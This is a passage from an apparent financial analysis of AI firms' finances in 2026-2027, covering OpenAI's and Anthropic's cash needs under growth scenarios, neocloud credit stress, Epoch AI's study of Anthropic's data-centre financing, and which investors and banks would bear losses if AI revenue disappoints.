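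OpenAI's loss grew more slowly than its sales in the third quarter. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of revenue.

OpenAI's plan for 2027 requires much faster improvement, from burning $1.29 for each dollar of revenue in 2026 to burning 38 cents. Its recent forecasts have been poor. The $45 billion burn is about 80 percent more than it had planned, and in October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

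### What Anthropic owes in 2027

Zitron's *Credit Crunch* (2026) puts Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts at $413 billion, less than half of the company's own later total of $900.9 billion. The timing of the payments matters more for 2027 than either total. Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and an average of about $117 billion a year after that. Three-quarters of the first figure plus one-quarter of the second gives about $82 billion for calendar 2027. This estimate is rough because payments rise as suppliers deliver more computers.

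### Two scenarios

Percentage growth rates are a poor guide to future revenue for companies growing this fast. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would reach $287 billion in 2027. Growth in dollars has been steadier, with quarterly revenue rising by $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $5.5 billion in the third.

In the "growth continues" scenario, each firm adds the same number of dollars every quarter as it did in the third quarter of 2026, which is $5.5 billion for Anthropic and $3.3 billion for OpenAI. In the "growth halves" scenario, each adds half as much.

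Anthropic pays the $82 billion computing bill in both scenarios. Its other costs stay at 31 percent of revenue, the share implied by its third-quarter margin and computing costs. OpenAI spends $145 billion in both scenarios, the sum of its forecast revenue of $105 billion and forecast cash burn of $40 billion. Anthropic's opening cash is based on the assumption that it broke even in the fourth quarter, excluding the money it raised.

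| $ billion, 2027 | Anthropic, growth continues | Anthropic, growth halves | OpenAI, growth continues | OpenAI, growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | 251 | 251 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Committed funding | 15 | 15 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Revenue | 145 | 107 | 86 | 63 |
| Running costs and compute payments | −127 | −115 | −145 | −145 |
| **Change during the year** | **+18** | **−8** | **−59** | **−82** |
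| **Cash and credit left at the end** | **284** | **258** | **Opening cash and funding, minus 59** | **Opening cash and funding, minus 82** |

Anthropic would not come close to running short of cash in either scenario. If its revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would lose about $35 billion in 2027 and still have $231 billion of cash and credit. If growth halved and the computing bill were twice the estimate, it would have about $176 billion.

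Anthropic's bills get harder to pay after 2027. If its revenue stayed flat and its payments averaged $117 billion a year, it would lose about $70 billion a year, and its remaining money would last about three years. It is also likely to sign more contracts, since Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power than it has already reserved. Anthropic could get into trouble later by overspending, but it has a lot of time to change its plans.

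Whether OpenAI runs short depends on how much cash and committed funding it has at the start of 2027, a figure it hasn't published. It needs at least $59 billion to get through the year if growth continues at the same pace, and at least $82 billion if growth halves. Both are well above the $40 billion in its own plan, because the plan assumes faster growth. To take in $105 billion, OpenAI would have to add about $4.6 billion to its revenue every quarter instead of $3.3 billion.

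The $59 billion and $82 billion figures are somewhat pessimistic, since a company with fewer customers needs fewer chips to serve them. If OpenAI could save 30 cents for each dollar of missing revenue, it would need about $53 billion or $70 billion instead. If it exceeded its planned cash burn by 80 percent, as it did in 2026, it would burn a similar amount, $72 billion.

### What could close the gap at OpenAI

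OpenAI can bring in money or postpone payments. The amounts below are for the "growth halves" scenario, where it needs $82 billion.

| Step | Effect on 2027 cash, $ billion | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close the current funding round | +20 | Investors have been slow to commit |
| Sell 5 percent of the company at a value of $1.25 trillion | +62.5 | Buyers may insist on a lower price |
| Borrow $20 billion at 8.5 percent | +18 | OpenAI must repay it later |
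| Postpone a tenth of compute payments | About +13 | Suppliers have to agree |
| Receive new capacity three months late | +16, or about +10 if sales also slip | Customers may go elsewhere |

The funding round and the share sale together would bring in $82.5 billion, just enough to cover the need even if OpenAI started the year with no cash.

Share sales are the obvious first choice, and Anthropic showed in November that stock market investors would put more than $100 billion into an AI company at once. OpenAI has had more difficulty. Its current round would sell less than 2 percent of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, but Dina reports that it has had to give investors more time. That could mean OpenAI can wait for the money, or that too few investors have agreed to buy.

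OpenAI's asking price of $1.25 trillion is a likely obstacle to going public. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, only 12 percent more, although it had higher revenue and far smaller losses. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." Two others said OpenAI might have to go public at a lower price. Selling 5 percent of the company at half the asking price would raise only $31 billion.

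New debt is possible but expensive for a company without a rating from a major agency. The 8.5 percent in the table is the rate on the part of Anthropic's chip debt that Broadcom didn't guarantee. Zitron, who expects both firms to have junk ratings, notes that the ten-year US government bond yield had risen above 5.3 percent by October. Other borrowers pay more than the government, so their rates rise when its rate does. Zitron argues that the two firms will need at least $50 billion of debt a year and are very unlikely to get it.

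Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. The drop supports Zitron, but single months can mislead. The $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips helped make June's total unusually large, and the $63 billion deal in October was nearly three times September's total. Lenders seem to be still lending but more selectively, and OpenAI is one of the weaker borrowers.

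Renegotiation costs less and may be hard for outsiders to spot. According to Gradient Flow, a supplier could call postponed deliveries "capacity rephasing" and present a lower price as a new partnership. Anthropic can also cut its payments without a supplier's agreement by leaving its SpaceXAI contracts as early as possible. That would save about $21 billion of the $37 billion it might otherwise pay SpaceXAI in 2027.

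OpenAI could also rent out computers it didn't need, and the market for them is strong at the moment. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, thinks Microsoft could realistically pay SpaceX $50 billion a year for each gigawatt, which is more than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of what a gigawatt costs to build. Microsoft has signed contracts for 10 gigawatts this year, but most of that capacity arrives in late 2027 and 2028, and Microsoft needs computers before then. But if demand for AI fell, Microsoft would need fewer computers just when OpenAI wanted to rent out its own.

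OpenAI usually starts paying for computers only when it receives them, so a construction delay leaves it with more cash for a while. But the delay also holds up some computers that OpenAI needs to serve new customers, which is why the table gives two figures.

### The case for a crunch

Groundbreaker argues that most of the bills for compute contracts AI firms signed in 2025 and 2026 come due in 2027 and 2028, because payments generally begin when the supplier delivers and a gigawatt-scale data center takes 24 to 36 months to build. The firms had to commit to those amounts before they knew how many customers they would have.

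OpenAI could therefore run short of cash even while demand kept growing, like the telecom companies of the late 1990s. Those companies had borrowed to build their own networks, whereas OpenAI has promised to rent computing capacity.

In Gradient Flow's summary of Groundbreaker's numbers, OpenAI's committed computing costs reach more than 200 percent of revenue in 2027. To bring them down to 100 percent, OpenAI would have to grow its revenue by about 217 percent a year from 2025. Revenue would then rise from nearly $13 billion in 2025 to about $130 billion in 2027, so the computing bill in the essay must be around $130 billion and the expected revenue less than $65 billion.

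OpenAI now forecasts $105 billion of revenue, which would lower the ratio to about 124 percent. But the $65 billion that Groundbreaker used is close to the $63 billion in the "growth halves" scenario, so its ratio is roughly what OpenAI would face if its revenue grew more slowly but its computing bill didn't.

The $130 billion bill may be too high. It would leave only about $15 billion of OpenAI's planned $145 billion for staff and everything else, which seems too little for a company that already spends about $84 billion a year. OpenAI probably expects some capacity to arrive later than Groundbreaker expects, or has already changed some contracts. But the estimate isn't absurd, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030, or $150 billion a year if spread evenly from 2026.

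The comparison with teaser-rate mortgages is less convincing. A homeowner whose teaser rate ended paid more each month for the same house, whereas OpenAI gets more computers when its bills go up, and it can use them to earn more. JRT Studio treats the comparison as an entertaining way to introduce the essay's main point, how many data centers will open over the following 18 months.

### The best reply

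According to Epoch AI, investors have been willing to pay for computing power well before an AI firm can afford it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified almost $50 billion of debt for the project: $34.5 billion for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Lenders had arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

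The timing of the loans also reduces some of the risk Groundbreaker describes. Lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. If deliveries are late, Anthropic's suppliers borrow later, so debt doesn't build up for chips that haven't arrived.

But these loans go to the companies that own the chips and buildings, so they don't help Anthropic pay its bills, including the rent it owes those companies. Epoch AI's evidence shows that someone will finance the computers, while Groundbreaker asks whether the AI firm can keep paying for them. Easier financing for new data centers may leave AI firms owing more rent.

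For Anthropic, the better reply to the prediction of a shortfall is that it has about $250 billion in cash and its business roughly breaks even. OpenAI has no publicly known reserve of that size, so its defenders have to rely on its growth and its ability to keep raising money. Its revenue rose almost 50 percent in one quarter, and investors have kept funding it through larger losses than Mallaby's critics or supporters had reason to expect in January. The best evidence against this defense is the unfinished funding round.

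### Needing money and being insolvent

A company can run short of cash without being insolvent. It becomes insolvent if it can't pay its debts when they fall due, or if it owes more than its assets are worth. Startups often need new funding, and most are solvent when they ask for it.

OpenAI could cover even a large cash shortage by selling a fairly small share of the company. To raise $82 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to give new investors about 6 percent, or about 12 percent at half that valuation. Existing shareholders would dislike the lower price, but OpenAI would pay its suppliers in full. It would risk insolvency only if investors refused to buy at almost any price and suppliers also refused to change their contracts.

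Some suppliers would lose heavily if they refused to help OpenAI. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee about $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments at an 8 GW campus in Ohio, according to The Signal. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could owe that money and also lose one of its largest customers, so it would have good reason to help with a smaller amount first. Suppliers can give OpenAI time to find investors, though they can't support it indefinitely.

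OpenAI will need outside funding for more than a year. In a July presentation, it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, which leaves about $193 billion for the next three years, or $64 billion a year. Groundbreaker estimates that OpenAI will need $400 billion to $500 billion of outside funding over the five years. Even on OpenAI's own figures, selling 5 percent of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation would cover only about one of the last three years.

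## Would a shortage of finance slow the growth of frontier computing power?

A shortage of finance would slow neoclouds first. It would affect the leading AI firms later and probably less, but their growth still depends on someone paying for many new computers. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's has grown faster, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

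### How a shortage would spread

Neoclouds would lose access to credit first because they borrow heavily and have little income from other businesses. When interest rates rise, a hyperscaler can pay for more of its chips with its own cash, while a neocloud has to accept the higher rate or buy fewer chips.

If finance ran short, developers would delay new campuses, since they can't start building until lenders commit the money. Campuses already under construction would mostly go ahead, so AI firms might not notice the missing capacity for two or three years. Anthropic's contracts follow this pattern. By the end of September 2027, it expects to pay only 2 percent of the commitments that can be ended early or that depend on a supplier getting financing, buildings or permits, according to figures from Cape Fear Advisors.

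Hyperscalers would put more of their new work in buildings they own, because fewer landlords could borrow to build for them. Although they might leave the buildings they already rent in a slump, they would have little reason to do so in a finance shortage, because computers would still be scarce.

AI firms would have to divide the available computers between research and paying users. Anthropic faced this choice in the spring of 2026, when demand outgrew its capacity and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic may have ordered too few computers, so that shortage was not necessarily caused by a lack of money.

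### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

CoreWeave, which owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, shows how quickly lenders can change their minds. It sold bonds that month at a yield of 9.675 percent, and by mid-October they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). In early November, the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond passed 16 percent, according to a CNBC report cited in Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and at 16 percent this one would sell for about 77 cents on the dollar.

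CoreWeave's shares also fell about 15.5 percent on October 14. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not attribute the fall to a single cause, though a high inflation figure had pushed up government bond yields that morning. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company and act irrationally.

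A general rise in interest rates explains only a small part of the change. The average yield on junk bonds was 8.41 percent that week, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Investors were demanding over six percentage points more from CoreWeave than from a typical risky borrower.

Only four months earlier, lenders had been getting more comfortable with CoreWeave. In June, the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 percent for a data center that CoreWeave rents, down from 10 percent the previous November (Stan (2026), *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). That debt isn't directly comparable to CoreWeave's own bonds, whose holders depend on the whole company rather than one building.

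Other neoclouds have turned to less secure borrowing. Nebius took a $3.5 billion, 364-day loan from Citi whose interest margin rises every 90 days, according to the newsletter Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). If Nebius used the money for chips that earn back their cost evenly over five years, it would recover $0.7 billion within the year and need new lenders for the other $2.8 billion. Hyperion's long-term bonds avoid this mismatch. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, called off its share offering in October, with up to $550 million of advance payments for chips due by December.

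A higher interest rate alone would not stop most neoclouds from buying chips. Suppose a company borrows $100 to buy chips and repays it in equal yearly payments over five years. It pays $26 a year at 9.675 percent interest and $30 at 15 percent, an increase of 14 percent. The increase is small because most of the money goes to repaying principal. Oracle recently re-rented old GPUs at prices 20 percent higher, and an increase of that size would more than cover the higher payments. For a building paid off over 20 years, the same rise in interest adds 39 percent to the yearly payment. The bigger danger for neoclouds is that lenders refuse to lend at any rate, or that GPU rents fall.

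### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI studied Anthropic's $50 billion buildout to test whether finance would hold back the largest AI firms. It used public disclosures to work out who had lent money for the chips and buildings, whose payments would repay the lenders, and who would pay if Anthropic didn't.

The chip debt has three parts, and Broadcom guarantees most of it. It pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years.

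| Part of the debt | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Protected by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Fluidstack rents the buildings at five sites and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The last column divides the debt by the power available to the computers.

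| Site | Developer | Power for computers, MW | Debt, $ billion | Debt per MW, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| **Total** | | **1,428** | **15.2** | **10.6** |

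Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75 percent interest even with Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that lenders worry about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's promise.

It concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing power in the near term. Anthropic didn't need the cash to buy $35 billion of equipment, because its promise to pay rent attracted lenders and its suppliers made that promise more credible. Epoch AI expects larger deals to follow as revenue grows and lenders see the first payments arrive. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have described the chip deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI by 2028.

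### What the conclusion depends on

The plan for 20 GW depends on how much risk the guarantors can take. On the terms of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would need about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom's guarantees would total up to $580 billion. Its exposure at any one time would be smaller, because Anthropic and others would be repaying the early loans before the last ones began. But a $30 billion guarantee is weak evidence that Broadcom could support a program 20 times as large.

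A supplier's support isn't always enough to get a data center funded, either. The neocloud TensorWave has signed a $6.5 billion lease for a data center in Texas that relies on the credit of the chip maker AMD. At the end of October, Second Order by TKN reported that the data center's developer still had no money to build it.

Anthropic is also an unusually attractive customer. Its revenue grew so fast that lenders who took a chance on it early were soon proved right, so the case doesn't show how they would have reacted if revenue had disappointed. Epoch AI also studied loans that lenders had agreed to make. A similar study of Firmus or TensorWave would probably have found that finance was the main obstacle.

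The study came out on August 12, two months before CoreWeave's bonds fell. That fall has not stopped Anthropic from getting financing so far, as its $63 billion chip deal in October shows. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore looks right for Anthropic in the near term, but it is much less certain for OpenAI and wrong for the weaker neoclouds.

### Money, chips, power and construction

Anthropic seems to be short of computing power more than money. It wrote in its draft prospectus that it could not get all the computing power it wanted, although it had reserved more than $600 billion worth, according to 金融界's *算力缺口倒逼 7500 亿美元豪赌* (2026). It also reported $5.0 billion of short-term computing for a single quarter, at higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that worldwide demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process,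 appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects processors and memory to be a tighter limit than electricity. In a summary of his views, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, he forecasts a severe shortage of the fast memory that sits next to AI processors, but thinks the US can add 20 GW of power a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades. Janus Henderson's lower estimate of 85 GW by 2030 and the four-year average wait for a grid connection that Van Nieuwerburgh reports both suggest that power will be harder to get than Patel expects.

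Others think money is already the main problem. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes growing fear and exasperation among lenders. The two views mostly concern different companies. Neoclouds can't borrow enough to buy the chips they want, while Anthropic and Microsoft have money but can't find enough computers.

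A shortage of finance at the neoclouds may therefore have little effect on total computing power. If chip makers are selling everything they can produce, a chip that CoreWeave can't afford goes to Microsoft or Google instead. Total capacity falls only if the buyers with money don't want the extra chips or have nowhere to put them.

### If funding fell by a quarter

Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast requires about 23 GW of new US capacity a year, which would cost $938 billion a year at $41 billion per gigawatt. If companies could raise only three-quarters of the money, they could build about 17 GW a year, nearly 6 GW less. A one-year shortage would take 3 percent off the 183 GW he expects by 2032. A shortage from 2027 through 2032 would take off about 34 GW, or 19 percent.

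These figures assume that companies cut spending on buildings and chips by the same proportion. The loss would be larger if the $235 billion came out of only one, because a gigawatt of working capacity needs both.

| Where companies cut $235 billion | Capacity lost in a year, GW |
|---|---|
| Chips and buildings in proportion | 5.7 |
| Only chips and other equipment | 8.4 |
| Only buildings and power supply | 18.0 |

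Outside lenders have put most of their money into buildings and power supply, so a credit shortage would affect those most. Hyperscalers could avoid most of the extra loss by moving some of their own cash from chips to construction.

The loss would be smaller if something other than finance already limited construction. If Patel is right that the US can add 20 GW of power a year, companies couldn't build 23 GW anyway, and the funding cut would reduce the amount they build by about 3 GW.

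Computing power would still grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If companies had added a quarter less capacity, the total would have grown 2.2-fold and reached the same level about ten weeks later.

A shortage of finance might slow the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power less than it slows growth in the world total. Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI firms use a minority of the world's AI computing power, so they could keep growing for a time by outbidding other users. Once they used most of it, they could grow only as fast as the total.

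### Why AI progress might not slow as much

Companies can also improve AI without more computers, by finding better ways to design and train models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

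Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations is a small amount of work for a frontier firm's computers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have the computing power of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, they could finish the training in less than two days. A shortage of finance is therefore unlikely to stop a leading firm from training a model of that size.

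But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it to test new ideas, and most of the computing happens in experiments and in serving users, not in the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

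speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With a quarter less research compute and the same labor, progress would be only 12 percent slower, since 0.75^0.45 is 0.88. The exponents are assumed, not measured, but the formula shows why the effect depends on how a firm uses its computers.

Suppose an AI firm planned to use 600 MW for customers and 400 MW for research, and gets 750 MW instead of 1,000.

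| How the firm responds | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts both uses by a quarter | 300 MW | 12% slower |
| Cuts both, and AI agents on the same computers do all the research labor | 300 MW | 25% slower |
| Protects customers and cuts only research, with human researchers | 150 MW | 36% slower |

A firm short of money would be tempted to keep serving customers, who bring in revenue, and cut the computing power it uses for research. Progress could then slow by more than the fall in its total computing power. The effect is larger if the firm relies on AI agents for research, because they also run on that computing power, and the firm would lose labor as well as experiments.

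Some new methods also work much better in very large training runs, so slower growth in computing power would make them less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. He examines whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more hardware, and guesses that this dependence on scale would slow that process only slightly.

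### Why funding could stop suddenly

Investors' willingness to pay for data centers depends partly on what they expect other investors to do. In *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero shows how a boom of this kind can be rational and still end abruptly. In his model, the economy can settle in one of two stable states, one with little capital, no AI and high interest rates, and the other with a lot of capital, widespread AI and low interest rates.

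Optimism can move the economy from the first state to the second. Investors value AI equipment at more than it costs to replace, so companies build more of it. AI then does work that people used to do, which shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. The owners are richer and save a larger share of their income than workers do, and the extra savings eventually push interest rates down. Low interest rates make future profits worth more today, which justifies the high valuations that started the boom.

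The same process can run in reverse. If investors start to expect the boom to fail, valuations drop and companies invest less. The wealth and savings that would have lowered interest rates never appear, so the boom does fail, even if AI is as good as before.

Investment can fall much further than valuations. In the model, the capital stock grows at the rate

ψ ln *q* − δ

where *q* is the market value of equipment divided by its replacement cost, δ is the share that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. Suppose δ is 20 percent and ψ is 1. If *q* is 1.4, companies add new equipment equal to 34 percent of the existing stock each year, and the stock grows by 14 percent. If *q* falls to 1.1, they add less than 10 percent and the stock shrinks. A 21 percent fall in valuations has cut investment by 72 percent.

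Higher borrowing costs can do more lasting damage. In Caballero's model, the extra interest that AI companies pay adds to the return their investments must earn. If the extra interest is high enough, the high-investment state no longer exists, and optimism can't restore it. Equipment that becomes obsolete faster has the same effect. More productive AI has the opposite effect and can make the high-investment state the only possible outcome.

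Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and doesn't claim that current prices are rational. His model has no defaults or long-term loan contracts. Real lenders have often committed their money years ahead, as Anthropic's have for its chips, so computing power would keep growing for some time after new funding stopped. A gigawatt-scale data center takes two to three years to build, so if funding stopped at the end of 2026, the drop in new campus openings would come mainly in 2029. The stop could affect computing power sooner at buildings whose owners or tenants have not yet arranged the money for chips.

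## Who would bear the losses if AI revenue disappoints?

Shareholders would lose first, including those of the technology companies that have promised to pay for computers and buildings whether or not they need them. Lenders would lose next. Van Nieuwerburgh's early count suggests that banks hold about half of the debt behind these data center deals, and losses at banks can spread to the rest of the economy.

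### Who loses first on one campus

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion without its chips. The owners put in $2 billion, and bondholders and banks lend $6 billion. A private credit fund lends the remaining $2 billion and agrees to be repaid only after the other lenders. Then the tenant goes bankrupt, nobody has guaranteed the rent, and the owners have to sell.

| Campus sells for | Owners lose | Private credit fund loses | Bondholders and banks lose |
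|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $7 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

If a stronger company has guaranteed the debt, its shareholders pay before any lender loses money. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that large technology companies could absorb weaker firms' losses in this way, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). GPU makers have taken on a similar risk by guaranteeing a minimum value for chips used as collateral.

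The owners are mostly developers, infrastructure funds, REITs and private equity firms. Pension funds invest in many of these, so some retirement savings would be among the first money lost.

Private credit funds have more equity to absorb losses than most lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their leverage at about 50 percent, compared with about 90 percent for banks. A fund with $20 billion of loans would have about $10 billion from its investors and $10 billion of borrowed money. If it lost the $2 billion it had lent to the campus, its investors would lose 20 percent of their money and its own lenders would lose nothing.

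Those investors might not be able to get their money out. In *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, 樊志菁 (2026) writes that private credit funds were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn and that more money was leaving than coming in. The limits save a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry but leave its investors exposed to later losses.

Bondholders can lose money even if the borrower never misses a payment. Anyone who bought CoreWeave's 2032 bond at face value and sold it in November, when it yielded 16 percent, lost roughly a quarter of what they paid. An investor who holds the bond to maturity loses money only if CoreWeave defaults.

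Life insurers can usually hold on to debt that has fallen in value, but they owe fixed sums to their policyholders, so their own capital must absorb any loss. Suppose an insurer has $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, including $5 billion of AI debt. If that debt loses 30 percent of its value, the insurer loses $1.5 billion, or 19 percent of its capital. The Federal Reserve found that life insurers' leverage was already high by historical standards. It also named them among the main holders of the riskier debt, along with high-yield bond funds and business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms and often sell shares to the public.

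A pension fund with the same holdings would lose 1.5 percent of its assets. In a traditional pension plan, the employer has to make up the difference, and for public employees that means taxpayers. In an individual retirement account, the saver takes the loss.

Taxpayers have a stake in the data centers too. Van Nieuwerburgh points out in 许's transcript that many states give them tax exemptions on equipment and discounts on electricity. If a campus fails, the state will have given up that revenue and received little in return. Some states have begun to withdraw these benefits.

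### How much the banks hold

On the Brookings podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that lenders had provided about $1.4 trillion of debt to structures like Hyperion, and that banks held $700 billion to $800 billion of it. He called the count preliminary. The Federal Reserve publishes the closest official figures, but they cover different things.

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, total debt | About $1.4 trillion | Debt issued to off-balance-sheet data center structures |
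| Van Nieuwerburgh, held by banks | $700–800 billion | The banks' part of that debt |
| Federal Reserve, public debt | More than $1.1 trillion | Publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing |
| Federal Reserve, bank exposure | Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to big technology firms, developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities |

The two bank figures are hard to reconcile. If both are right and cover the same banks, structures like Hyperion account for about three-quarters of the Federal Reserve's total, which leaves only about $250 billion for everything else, including direct lending to some of the largest companies in the world. Van Nieuwerburgh may have included foreign and smaller American banks, or loans that banks have since sold.

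His figure also looks high next to Morgan Stanley's forecast that private credit funds would supply most of the debt. But the same money may have been counted at different points in the two estimates. When a bank lends to a private credit fund and the fund lends to a data center, either the bank or the fund could appear as the lender.

A bank takes less risk when it lends through a private credit fund than when it lends directly. If a bank lends $9 billion directly to a $10 billion campus, it starts to lose money once the campus has lost a tenth of its value. If a fund makes the same loan with half of its own money and half borrowed from the bank, the bank is owed only $4.5 billion, and the campus would have to lose 55 percent of its value before the bank lost anything.

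Even in a serious bust, losses on these loans alone would probably not make American banks insolvent. Suppose banks hold $750 billion of the loans, a third of that defaults, and they recover 60 percent of the defaulted amount. They would lose $100 billion. American banks have roughly $25 trillion of assets. If those are funded 90 percent by debt, the banks have about $2.5 trillion of capital, and the loss would be 4 percent of it. A few banks with large holdings could still be in trouble.

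Van Nieuwerburgh has continued to work on the question with Zijin Su. The National Bureau of Economic Research published their paper, *Clouds of Credit: Mapping the Financial Web Behind AI Compute*, on November 16, 2026, as working paper 36032. The podcast count came a few weeks earlier, so it is best treated as a first estimate.

### 2001 or 2008

Van Nieuwerburgh asks whether a bust would be more like 2001, when technology shares crashed but banks stayed healthy, or 2008, when banks were badly damaged and cut lending across the economy. He says nobody yet has the measurements to answer this.

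*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, explains why the dot-com and 2008 crashes were so different. Internet companies in the 1990s raised most of their money by selling shares. When one failed, its shareholders lost their money and the damage mostly stopped there. Before 2008, people borrowed huge sums against their houses. As house prices fell, borrowers stopped paying, the firms that had lent to them couldn't pay their own lenders, and the losses passed from one firm to the next.

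That account understates the damage from the 2001 crash, because telecom companies had borrowed heavily and WorldCom's bondholders lost most of their money. But most of those losses fell on investors who could absorb them without becoming insolvent.

In early 2026, EPI saw little financial danger in AI, mainly because companies were paying for most of the investment out of profits. That is much less true now. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, cites figures showing that new borrowing paid for about 9 percent of the biggest AI spenders' capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. He still argues in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) that a repeat of 2008 is unlikely, citing differences in when the debts fall due, how much leverage the lenders have, and how worried everyone already is.

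The vehicles that banks used before 2008 had a maturity mismatch: their debts fell due long before the mortgages they owned. For example, a vehicle might own $100 million of mortgages and owe $95 million due in 90 days. As long as lenders keep renewing the debt, the vehicle earns the difference between the interest it receives and the interest it pays. If they refuse, it has to sell the mortgages at once. If it gets only $90 million, the lenders lose $5 million, even though the homeowners may still be paying on time. Other vehicles selling at the same time push prices down further.

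Beignet's bondholders can't demand early repayment just because they are worried. If AI demand falls, the bonds may lose value, but Beignet doesn't have to sell assets as long as Meta pays its rent.

The mismatch remains in construction loans and in short-term borrowing like Nebius's. Some private credit funds also let investors ask for their money back every few months, though the funds' loans last for years. The limits on withdrawals show that this is already causing some strain.

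Today's lenders are also less leveraged. Furman writes that the firms holding the riskiest assets before 2008 had 30 to 40 times as many assets as capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in the assets' value could wipe them out. A typical business development company has about one dollar of debt for each dollar of its investors' money, so its loans would have to lose about half their value to wipe it out. Household debt is lower too, at 66 percent of GDP, compared with 98 percent at its 2008 peak.

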